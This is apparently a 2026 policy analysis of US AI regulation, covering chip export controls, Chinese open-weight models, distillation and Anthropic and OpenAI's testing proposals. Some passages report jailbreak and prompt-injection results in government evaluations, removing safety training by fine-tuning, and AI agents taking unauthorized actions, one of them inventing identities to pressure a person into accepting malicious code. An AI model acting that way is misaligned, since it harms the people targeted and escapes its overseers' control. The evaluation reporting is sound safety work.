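Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia processor could rent one in, say, Malaysia, because US export controls covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Anthropic's May paper cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres. It also cited charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

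The Commerce Department moved to close the rental gap on November 16, 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), the rule restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule took effect three days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

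Anthropic and OpenAI had both asked the government to close loopholes that spring, but their requests were probably not the main reason for the rule's timing. US officials had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, since 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into the diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

US policy was mixed at the end of 2026. The government still allowed licensed sales to China of the H200, a chip more than two years old, but Nvidia had stopped shipping its Hopper chips there. Officials disagreed about how strict to be, and in early November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the issue.

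### Who pays

The largest measured loss falls on Nvidia, which is neither the proposer nor a rival AI developer. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the third quarter of 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), and its forecast no longer includes such sales. Nvidia will lose less profit if it can use the same factory capacity to make chips for other customers.

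Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Chinese developers for a limited supply of chips, so a rule that removes Chinese buyers could leave more chips for American buyers or hold down the price. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to do anything to receive this benefit. Data-centre operators in Southeast Asia, however, may lose either their Chinese customers or their supply of American chips.

Anthropic has taken some risk by campaigning for export controls, because it needs hundreds of thousands of chips and the controls would hurt a supplier's business. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and two months later Amodei attacked Nvidia's sales to China.

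Anthropic has also given up sales of its own. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies that are majority-owned by firms based in China or other restricted countries, wherever they operate. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, told the Senate that no other frontier developer had gone so far. Amodei said in February 2026 that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue.

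Anthropic gave that figure itself, without a breakdown. Its annual revenue rate was about $5 billion when it announced the restriction, so a loss of $300 million would have been about 6%. At the August 2026 rate of $65 billion, the same amount is less than 0.5%. The restriction may also have protected Anthropic, because some of the customers it turned away could have used Claude to build competing models. Even so, few companies give up 6% of their revenue for show, so the restriction is better evidence of sincerity than support for a rule that costs Anthropic nothing.

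Chip controls also harm American users of cheap Chinese models, though less visibly. These users can keep the models they have already downloaded, but if the controls work as intended, the next Chinese model will arrive later or be less capable, and American developers will have less reason to cut their prices.

### The dispute over Chinese open models

A ban on Chinese models would immediately raise costs for companies that rely on them. Suppose a startup spends $100,000 a year running a Chinese open-weight model and would have to pay $500,000 for an American model of similar quality. The ban would cost it $400,000 a year, much of which would go to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

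In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models. Reports followed that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models, and 77 organisations signed a letter defending open weights, according to PPC Land. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of trying to shield its closed models from competition (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026)).

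Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated such a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would only "protect US AI companies from competition" and would not stop a hostile government or a terrorist, since neither is likely to be a legitimate American business.

Amodei made a real concession by turning down the measure that would have helped Anthropic most directly. But he supported chip controls, action against distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would hold back the next Kimi before its release, so they could protect Anthropic from the same competitor without taking a model away from current users.

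OpenAI's signature is harder to reconcile with its 2025 submission. Its interests had changed, because it began releasing new open-weight models in August 2025 and a general restriction would have applied to them too. The other signatories also had a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Google rent out servers for them. Still, Google and OpenAI earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, so they defended competitors that could take some of it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as alone in defending a business model on which Google and OpenAI also still depend.

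### The complaints about distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. In July 2026, Chhabra said that "virtually all of China's leading labs" were distilling American models and that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week. He put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

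If those figures are right, stopping distillation would give every frontier developer in the United States several extra months of lead. But nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without distillation, and the estimate comes from a company that wants the practice stopped.

Anthropic asked Congress to make clear that "distillation attacks" are illegal. It also wanted penalties for Chinese labs and help for American developers to share information about the attacks with each other and the government. The White House published a memo on the problem, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill. After the release of Kimi K3, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. The Next Web wrote that this made Anthropic the only company in the open-weights debate with "a direct commercial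 injury".

A company that has been harmed can still have a valid complaint, whatever its market share. Opening thousands of accounts under false names to evade a ban is cheating. Even the open-weights letter, as Amodei describes it, accepted that targeted legal and commercial measures should address distillation.

Whom a law would affect depends on how broadly Congress defines the offence. A ban on fraudulent access from restricted countries would affect Chinese labs and the middlemen who supply them with accounts, while a ban on all distillation would also affect American startups and universities that train small models on the outputs of large ones. OpenAI and Anthropic already forbid customers from using their services to build competing models, and a broad law could make it an offence to break that contract term. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on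 US-China AI Competition*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's warning that Anthropic's language is broad enough to hurt American developers.

Ding also doubts that Anthropic is the right company to complain, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. The settlement is relevant to how even-handed the developers' requests are, though it does not make distillation harmless. In 2025 OpenAI wanted freedom to train on other people's copyrighted work and protection against Chinese theft of its own intellectual property, both of which would have helped OpenAI.

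### The security case and its critics

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, then use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. On this view, the best protection is that China makes relatively few advanced chips, so it cannot train stronger models than American companies unless it gets American hardware. Whether Chinese models are open or closed makes no difference, because China might give the most dangerous one only to its army.

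Anthropic's second argument concerns safety. If Chinese labs are only just behind, American developers will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. A longer lead would allow more caution, but only if American developers used the time for safety work. They also compete with each other, and export controls do not limit a race between Anthropic and OpenAI.

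Nvidia's main objection is that controls will encourage China to develop its own chips, creating long-term competitors (eWeek's *Davos 2026*, 2026). Nvidia called the diffusion rule "unprecedented and misguided". While he was in the White House, Sacks similarly defended sales of weaker chips by arguing that they would keep Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, from having the Chinese market to itself. Chinese commentators in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, also expected a shift to domestic chips.

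The evidence on Huawei's production conflicts. Anthropic cited an analysis that found Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But according to an account in Brussels Report, US officials concluded that Huawei could make a few million Ascend 910C chips in 2026, compared with an estimate of 200,000 for the whole Ascend line in 2025. The first estimate measures computing power and the second counts chips, and each supported the policy of the people who used it. Anthropic wanted tighter controls, while the officials' conclusion was part of the background to Trump's approval of H200 sales.

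Anthropic replies to Nvidia that China began spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls and would continue if they ended. This is plausible, but a Chinese developer that can buy Nvidia chips still has less reason to buy Huawei's, even if the government subsidises both the factory and the customer.

Ding objected to the controls in May 2026 on grounds of timing. He argued that technologies like electricity took decades to change armies and economies, and that if AI takes ten years or more, the controls will give China time to build its own chip industry and will therefore bring less benefit. Four months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. That weakens Ding's case on how quickly models will improve, but not his evidence on how slowly organisations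 adopt them. Ding also warns that tighter chip controls will make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, which Amodei says he wants.

Beijing pointed to the same tension after Amodei's September essay. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

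### Telling a security rule from a commercial one

Knowing who bears the burden of a rule does not settle whether Xiao's suspicion is right, because a sincere supporter and a cynical one would ask for the same rule. Anthropic says it wants the United States to lead China by 12 to 24 months. As one of the leading American AI developers, it would benefit if the policy succeeded.

Support from people with no commercial stake is more informative. The United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and well before Anthropic had a product to protect. The Trump administration has loosened the controls but kept some form of them. The controls therefore seem unlikely to have originated with the AI developers. Independent opinion on whether to tighten them is less clear. Ding notes that several of the former Biden officials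 who shaped AI policy now work for Anthropic, and that other experts hope to.

A rule meant to protect the developers' business would probably also hit rivals in friendly countries, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, which compete with Anthropic and OpenAI for business customers. Amodei wants democracies to "freely share chips" and chipmaking equipment with each other, which would help Mistral and Cohere. OpenAI's 2025 submission proposed removing the caps on chips for allies, although this would also have made it easier for OpenAI to build data centres abroad. On the whole, the two developers' proposals treat China differently from allied competitors, as a security rule should.

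The diffusion rule fits this pattern less well. It put France and Canada in its top tier but capped exports to countries such as Poland, Switzerland and Israel. Anthropic, citing smuggling, wanted to lower the number of chips these countries could import without a licence, but it also wanted countries with secure data centres to be able to get more. Few of Anthropic's serious rivals were in the capped countries, so the commercial benefit would have been small.

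Developers can also show good faith by accepting controls on what they sell. Anthropic faced this choice in June 2026, when the administration put its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls and barred foreign nationals from using them. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that critics saw this as de facto licensing. A US official later described the curbs as brief and said they were meant to protect infrastructure (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*).

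The order could have been expensive for Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) suggested that customers might avoid long contracts with Anthropic or OpenAI, just before both companies were expected to sell shares to the public. It also noted that losing some users early saved Anthropic money because the models were expensive to run. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that the order would "push scale for Chinese open-source models". This applies Nvidia's argument about chips to Anthropic's own product.

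Anthropic objected that restrictions of this kind hurt defenders more than adversaries. Critics could fairly ask why it opposes limits on its own foreign sales while supporting limits on Nvidia's. One difference is that Anthropic can monitor a foreign customer and close the account, while Nvidia cannot take back a chip. Another is that the June order shut out allies, to whom Anthropic wants Nvidia to keep selling.

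The closer comparison is sales to China, where Anthropic had already set itself a stricter limit than the law required. The June order also counts against Sacks's theory that Anthropic's warnings are a commercial strategy. According to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), the company had used words about risk, regulation or restrictions about eight times as often as OpenAI that year, and critics said those warnings had helped cause the ban.

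## Testing and release limits for open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the model or monitor how people use it. Several duties besides monitoring are therefore harder for open-weight developers to meet than for a closed developer such as Anthropic, which can quickly add a filter or withdraw a model after release.

In Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24, 2026), defenders of open weights concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people can get around a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for harmful work, undoing its safety training or removing the code that blocks dangerous requests. One skilled person can do this and share the result with everyone else.

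### Rules that weigh more on open models

| Duty | Closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Be able to shut the model down | Switches off its own servers | Can stop its own copies but not the ones people have downloaded |
| Answer for modified versions | Decides who may fine-tune the model, and how | Answers for versions made by strangers |
| Monitor users | Checks its own logs | Has no logs of what people do on their own computers |
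| Pass tests with the safeguards removed | Can argue that customers cannot remove them | Has to assume that somebody will |

The wording of a shutdown duty can decide whether open release remains possible. During the debate over California's SB 1047, Senator Wiener said that the duty covered only models within the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the August 2024 draft applied it to every covered model, wherever the copies were. On that reading, no developer could have published a covered model's weights without breaking the law. The final text limited the duty to copies the developer controlled.

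Testing a model without its safeguards is the easiest of these duties to justify, because an attacker would remove them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists worst-case testing, including deliberate retraining for misuse, among its priorities for open models. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer is known to have reported such tests before release. A law requiring them would therefore add little work for OpenAI and much more for Meta or DeepSeek. It would add none for Anthropic if it covered only open models.

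An experiment by Qi and colleagues, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), is a good reason to test any model that customers can fine-tune, including closed ones. The researchers broke a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They did this to Meta's open Llama 2 and, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, to the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two cases still differ, because OpenAI could start screening its customers' data or close the service, while Meta could do nothing about the copies of Llama 2 that people already had.

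### The accusation, and what closed developers have asked for

In the best-known accusation, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told an Australian newspaper in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" (Business Insider). SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Ng called proposals to license AI "colossally dumb" but supported thoughtful regulation. In 2024 Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that Big Tech was trying to restrict open-source technology to extend its own dominance. Andreessen Horowitz and Meta, which had both fought SB 1047, signed the 2026 letter warning against "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition".

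The charge that closed developers use regulation against open-weight rivals is more convincing if it doesn't depend on them asking for a ban. They could instead persuade lawmakers that every powerful model needs user monitoring and an off switch. These rules would require almost no change from closed developers, who already have both, and would remove a competitor that anyone can download for free. An exemption for small firms would not protect Meta's open models or help the startups that rely on them.

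Some open-weight models compete with proprietary ones on price. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US federal body that tests frontier models, compared the cost of using the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model of similar ability. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

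Closed developers have publicly requested milder rules than the accusation suggests. Google and OpenAI even signed the open letter. In his July statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei backed mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks, with an exemption for less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He thinks open models may carry more risk, but wrote that this should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

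In August, Amodei added that good rules could "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks. He supported testing these models as they approach the frontier. He also doubted that open weights do much to spread power, since the companies with the most chips would still benefit most from them.

How much room testing rules leave for open-weight models depends on what happens after a model fails. Suppose an open model and a closed one both prove too helpful to hackers. The closed model's developer can add a filter on its servers, retake the test and launch a few weeks later. The open model's developer can't rely on a filter that users can switch off, so it has to retrain the model or keep the weights private. Amodei does not say in his two statements which fixes would count. He mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic on training models in separate modules,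 which might make open models safer, but a developer cannot plan a release around a method that may not work.

### Washington's tests and the exemption for open models

Before this dispute, NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, had advised the government to collect evidence on powerful open-weight models. It recommended standard testing and auditing methods and, if appropriate, compulsory audits.

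President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary programme. Developers can give the government a new model for up to 30 days before its wider release, so officials can test whether it can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. On August 4 officials showed companies the details. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. During the review, a participating company would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. The framework exempted open models and stated that nothing in it should restrict them after release.

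On its face, this was the opposite of what Ng had warned about. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would bear the delay and security costs for their closed models, while open-weight developers would be spared both. The exemption also suited the administration's industrial policy. On the day of the meeting, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice (Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026)).

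The exemption for open models was under review from the start. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials at the same meeting said they were considering adding these models. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities. Amodei supported this approach, subject to seeing the details. But as of September 10, the administration had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether it still exempted open models.

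Even the wider version of the voluntary programme would do little about the open models that worry Washington most. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that a programme based on voluntary cooperation "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese models (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). An American company that took part could wait 30 days to publish its weights, while Moonshot, Kimi's developer, could publish at any time. The extra burden would fall on American open-weight developers, who compete with both Anthropic and Moonshot.

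### What the tests of Chinese models found

CAISI can test Chinese companies' open-weight models without needing their cooperation, because it downloads the weights and runs the models on its own servers. Its results are the best evidence on whether the rules that apply to these developers correspond to the risk their models pose.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models were Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, of which only gpt-oss was open-weight. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. The same DeepSeek model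 was also 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in material it was handling, such as an email. In simulations, agents hijacked this way sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

Later Chinese models improved, and in November 2025 CAISI rated Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable so far, though still behind the leading American models. In April 2026 it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI estimated each model's ability from the tasks it solved and their difficulty. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving.

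GLM-5.2, released by the Beijing company Z.ai in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model and that it refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI did not check whether those answers were accurate, so the result shows the model's willingness to help but not how useful its help would be.

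In comparing safeguards, CAISI ran the American models with the filters that ordinary customers face, but ran GLM-5.2 from its weights, without any filters that Z.ai might use on its own service. This is the right way to judge a downloaded copy, but it may understate the safeguards on Z.ai's hosted product. CAISI also left the refusals trained into GLM-5.2 in place. An attacker could remove them, so the results understate how far someone could misuse the weights.

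A joint American and British test of Kimi K3 followed on July 23, before Moonshot's planned release of the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The network was weakly defended, and nobody was trying to stop the intruder.

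In these tests, the Chinese open models were easier to misuse than the leading American ones, which justifies some extra burden on the Chinese developers. But their models were also less capable of doing damage, which is a reason to put the heaviest duties on Anthropic and OpenAI.

### A matched comparison

Comparing two models of equal measured risk, one from the company that proposed a safety rule and one from a rival, can help show whether the rule favors its proposer. Researchers sometimes test for hiring discrimination in a similar way, by sending employers identical CVs under different names. If the rule treats both models alike, the rival's heavier burden elsewhere may reflect riskier models. If it doesn't, the difference needs another explanation, which could be that the rule protects the proposer from competition.

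CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in cyber capability to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, though weaker at ordinary software engineering. The two models can therefore be used to compare how a rule treats Anthropic and a rival. The White House framework is a suitable rule to check because Anthropic had urged the White House to test frontier models.

Both models had fallen behind the state of the art by August, so the framework would cover them only if the government set its threshold no higher than their shared level. If it had set the threshold there, the August 4 version would have made Opus 4.6 eligible for up to 30 days of government testing but exempted GLM-5.2 because its weights are public. That difference would have favoured the rival, Z.ai. Under the reported revision, both models would qualify, although Z.ai would have to volunteer. California's SB 53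 also favours Z.ai, whose 2025 revenue of $105 million is far below the $500 million at which the law's main duties begin. An exemption that spares startups would therefore also spare a company whose model matched Anthropic's at hacking.

However, equally capable models can pose different risks. Anthropic can block a hacker who uses Opus 4.6, but Z.ai can't block someone running GLM-5.2 on their own hardware. GLM-5.2 is therefore probably more dangerous in a criminal's hands, which makes its exemption harder to defend. A rule could be somewhat stricter with GLM-5.2 and still be fair.

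How much stricter the limits on open-weight models should be depends on how well a closed model's safeguards work. If Anthropic's filters stop nearly all misuse, that is a good reason to allow the sale of Opus 4.6, which is closed, and hold back GLM-5.2, which is open-weight. If a common jailbreak defeats the filters, the two models pose much the same risk and the rule should treat them alike. Anthropic would have to show by testing that its filters work well enough to justify looser limits.

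Comparing how a rule treats OpenAI's gpt-oss and an equally capable Chinese open model would show whether the rule penalised Chinese developers for their nationality, because neither company can recall its weights.

### Who chooses what to measure

The matched comparison assumes that someone has measured the right risk, and the choice of measure can decide which developers a rule restricts. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's software into working attacks, CAISI gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%. It tested the American models without their outer filters. A rule based on raw capability would therefore apply to the two closed American models first, while a rule based on whether safeguards survive tampering would apply to GLM-5.2 and might never apply to the other two.

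Even an honest choice of benchmarks can change whether a law covers a model. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had fixed its list of tests in advance, put the gap at eight months. A law that applied to models within six months of the frontier would cover V4 Pro based on DeepSeek's tests but not on CAISI's.

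The signatories of the open letter argue that the usual tests overlook the risks of closed models. Thieves can steal the weights, and outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails. If hospitals and banks all depend on a few providers, one failure can affect them all. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models do not measure these risks. They did measure how often DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's misleading narratives, which matters to the US government but provides little information about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

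Events in the summer of 2026 gave this objection some support. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in August the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Nextgov reported that one agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, which the volunteer refused to do. A test of how easily customers can misuse a model would not measure this danger, which can arise in the developer's own laboratory before release. But closed weights did not cause the incidents, since an open model with the same abilities could behave the same way, and its developer could not stop the copies.

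CAISI also has a stake in the results. Its official duties include representing American interests abroad and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards (CAISI). When it published the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the findings showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI also reported findings that don't suit that message, such as that DeepSeek V4 was often cheaper and that GLM-5.2 resisted known hijacking attacks. A British institute also took part in the Kimi K3 test, which gives some further protection against bias, though Britain is hardly neutral between the United States and China.

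Misuse tests also don't measure the benefits of open models. The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses first. Amodei doubts that wider access necessarily favours defenders, and his main example is biology. He argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. In software, a defender who finds a flaw can sometimes publish a fix within days. The case for restricting open weights is therefore stronger for biology than for hacking, but the White House programme was designed to test for hacking.

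The signatories would rather tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms" than assume that closed systems are safer. Waiting for evidence of harm is often reasonable for a closed model, because the developer can withdraw the model after the first serious incident. Open weights can't be withdrawn once they are released, so a regulator that waits for proof of harm can restrict only later releases.

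## The 2026 proposals for mandatory testing from Anthropic and OpenAI

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both asked the US government to require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, whether or not a model had caused harm. OpenAI published its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on June 2, the day President Trump signed the executive order that created the voluntary testing programme. Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* on June 10.

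The companies disagree mainly about what should happen after a bad test result. OpenAI would let the developer release the model anyway, while Anthropic wants the government to be able to block the release.

### What each text requires

Anthropic's rules would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The developer would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and automated research that makes the other three worse. An outside evaluator would read the developer's unredacted reports and publish its own view of the danger.

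A government agency could step in if the developer had not published its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Anthropic left the choice of remedy to lawmakers but listed several, including fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Amodei was firmer in the essay that accompanied the framework. He compared AI models to aircraft and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fall short of high safety standards.

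OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once the agency has the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

The executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the programme voluntary for developers and does not authorize any mandatory licence. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability, so outsiders cannot work out the threshold. The order limits reviews to 30 days, down from 90 in a May draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government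 access*. It does not cover biological weapons or loss of control, which Anthropic and OpenAI both want developers to test for.

OpenAI's deadline could let some models avoid the mandatory test. Suppose CAISI has 30 days for each evaluation and enough staff to finish four in that time. If developers submit six models at once, two can go on sale untested. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the requirement therefore binds only as far as CAISI can keep up with releases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, liked the blueprint overall but noted that a quick evaluation with no power to block a release "actively helps frontier labs". In return for a short wait, the developer gets an expert test and a result to show its customers.

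### Which provisions would be new for their authors

| Provision | Anthropic's framework | New for Anthropic? | OpenAI's blueprint | New for OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and model reports | Required, plus public risk reports every six months and a yearly certification | Partly; SB 53 already requires the framework and model reports | Required | Mostly not, for the same reason |
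| Outside review | Evaluator publishes its own view of the risks | Yes, as a legal duty | Yearly audit of compliance, plus technical assessments | Audit: no, once Illinois's law applies. Assessments: yes |
| Government test before release | Not required | No | Required for the most capable models | Barely; CAISI already tests OpenAI's models |
| Power to stop a release | Several options | Yes | None | No |
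| Penalties | Rise with global revenue | Yes | "Enforceable consequences", with no amount | Unclear |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | No | Required, with no deadline | No |
| Security | Full security programme and regular break-in tests | Partly; the EU's code already covers security | Protection for unreleased weights | Mostly not |
| Use by federal agencies | No rule | No | No unevaluated frontier systems | No |

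Anthropic's proposal would change more for Anthropic than OpenAI's would for OpenAI. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. If Congress set the maximum at 1% of global revenue, a developer earning $20 billion a year could owe $200 million.

The power to block models may burden Anthropic less than it seems. Two days after the framework came out, the government's export order against the Mythos and Fable models showed that officials could restrict a model without any new law. Anthropic wants the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard and developers to have a fast appeal to the courts. A formal power with those limits might leave the company safer than the improvised power officials had already used.

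OpenAI's blueprint, like SB 53, mostly turns existing practice into law. CAISI had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic before 2026 and has since signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois's audits. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* took this as a sign that leading companies do not expect the audits to be onerous. The most demanding new duty for OpenAI is probably the regular assessment of how far a developer has automated its own research. OpenAI says policymakers have little information on this.

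The ban on unevaluated systems in federal agencies would place almost no burden on OpenAI, but it would restrict developers without a recognized evaluation, such as Chinese companies and perhaps American startups. The rule has a clear security purpose, because government computers hold sensitive data. It may restrict Chinese models less than it appears to, because OpenAI wants evaluators to judge a system as deployed, with its safeguards. An American cloud company could therefore add filters to a Chinese open-weight model and submit the combination.

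Neither company's rule on incidents would clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face that July. Anthropic's definition of loss of control requires death or bodily injury, as SB 53's does. OpenAI's rule covers incidents involving deployed models, but OpenAI was still testing the agents that carried out the attack.

### Preemption and immunity

Both companies would accept preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Displacing the state laws on frontier models would save startups very little, because those laws exempt nearly every startup, though the usual argument for preemption is that startups cannot cope with 50 different sets of rules. Large developers would benefit more, because they would no longer have to file in several states or worry about stricter state laws in the future. The saving on filing would be modest, since the state laws are so alike.

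OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that address "the same frontier safety risks" once a federal framework is in place. Anthropic wants Congress to leave state law in place unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Even then, it wants Congress to override only state rules on particular functions, such as testing and incident reporting, and courts to resolve any doubt in favour of the states.

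Under Anthropic's condition, the federal law would be judged against Anthropic's own proposals instead of the state laws it would replace. Anthropic proposed 15 days for reporting an incident, while New York will require a report within 72 hours. Congress could therefore satisfy the condition and still give Anthropic more time to report than New York's law would.

The companies also differ on whether following the federal rules should protect a developer in court. Anthropic says that compliance should not confer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability. Suppose hackers use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues a developer that had followed every federal rule. Under Anthropic's proposal, the case would go ahead, though the developer could cite its compliance as evidence of care.

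OpenAI wrote only that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors". Ruling out "blanket" safe harbors would still allow narrower ones, such as for developers that complete a CAISI evaluation. It may also allow another bill like SB 3444, the Illinois liability bill that OpenAI had backed, because that bill protected only developers that published a protocol and did not act recklessly.

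Critics of preemption worry most about timing. Congress can displace state laws in a day, but the tests, definitions and trained evaluators that OpenAI's plan depends on may take years to put in place. The Institute for Security and Technology commentary warns of a gap between the end of the state laws and the start of a working federal system. Mowshowitz fears that Congress might never return to the subject, or that the government might enforce the law selectively.

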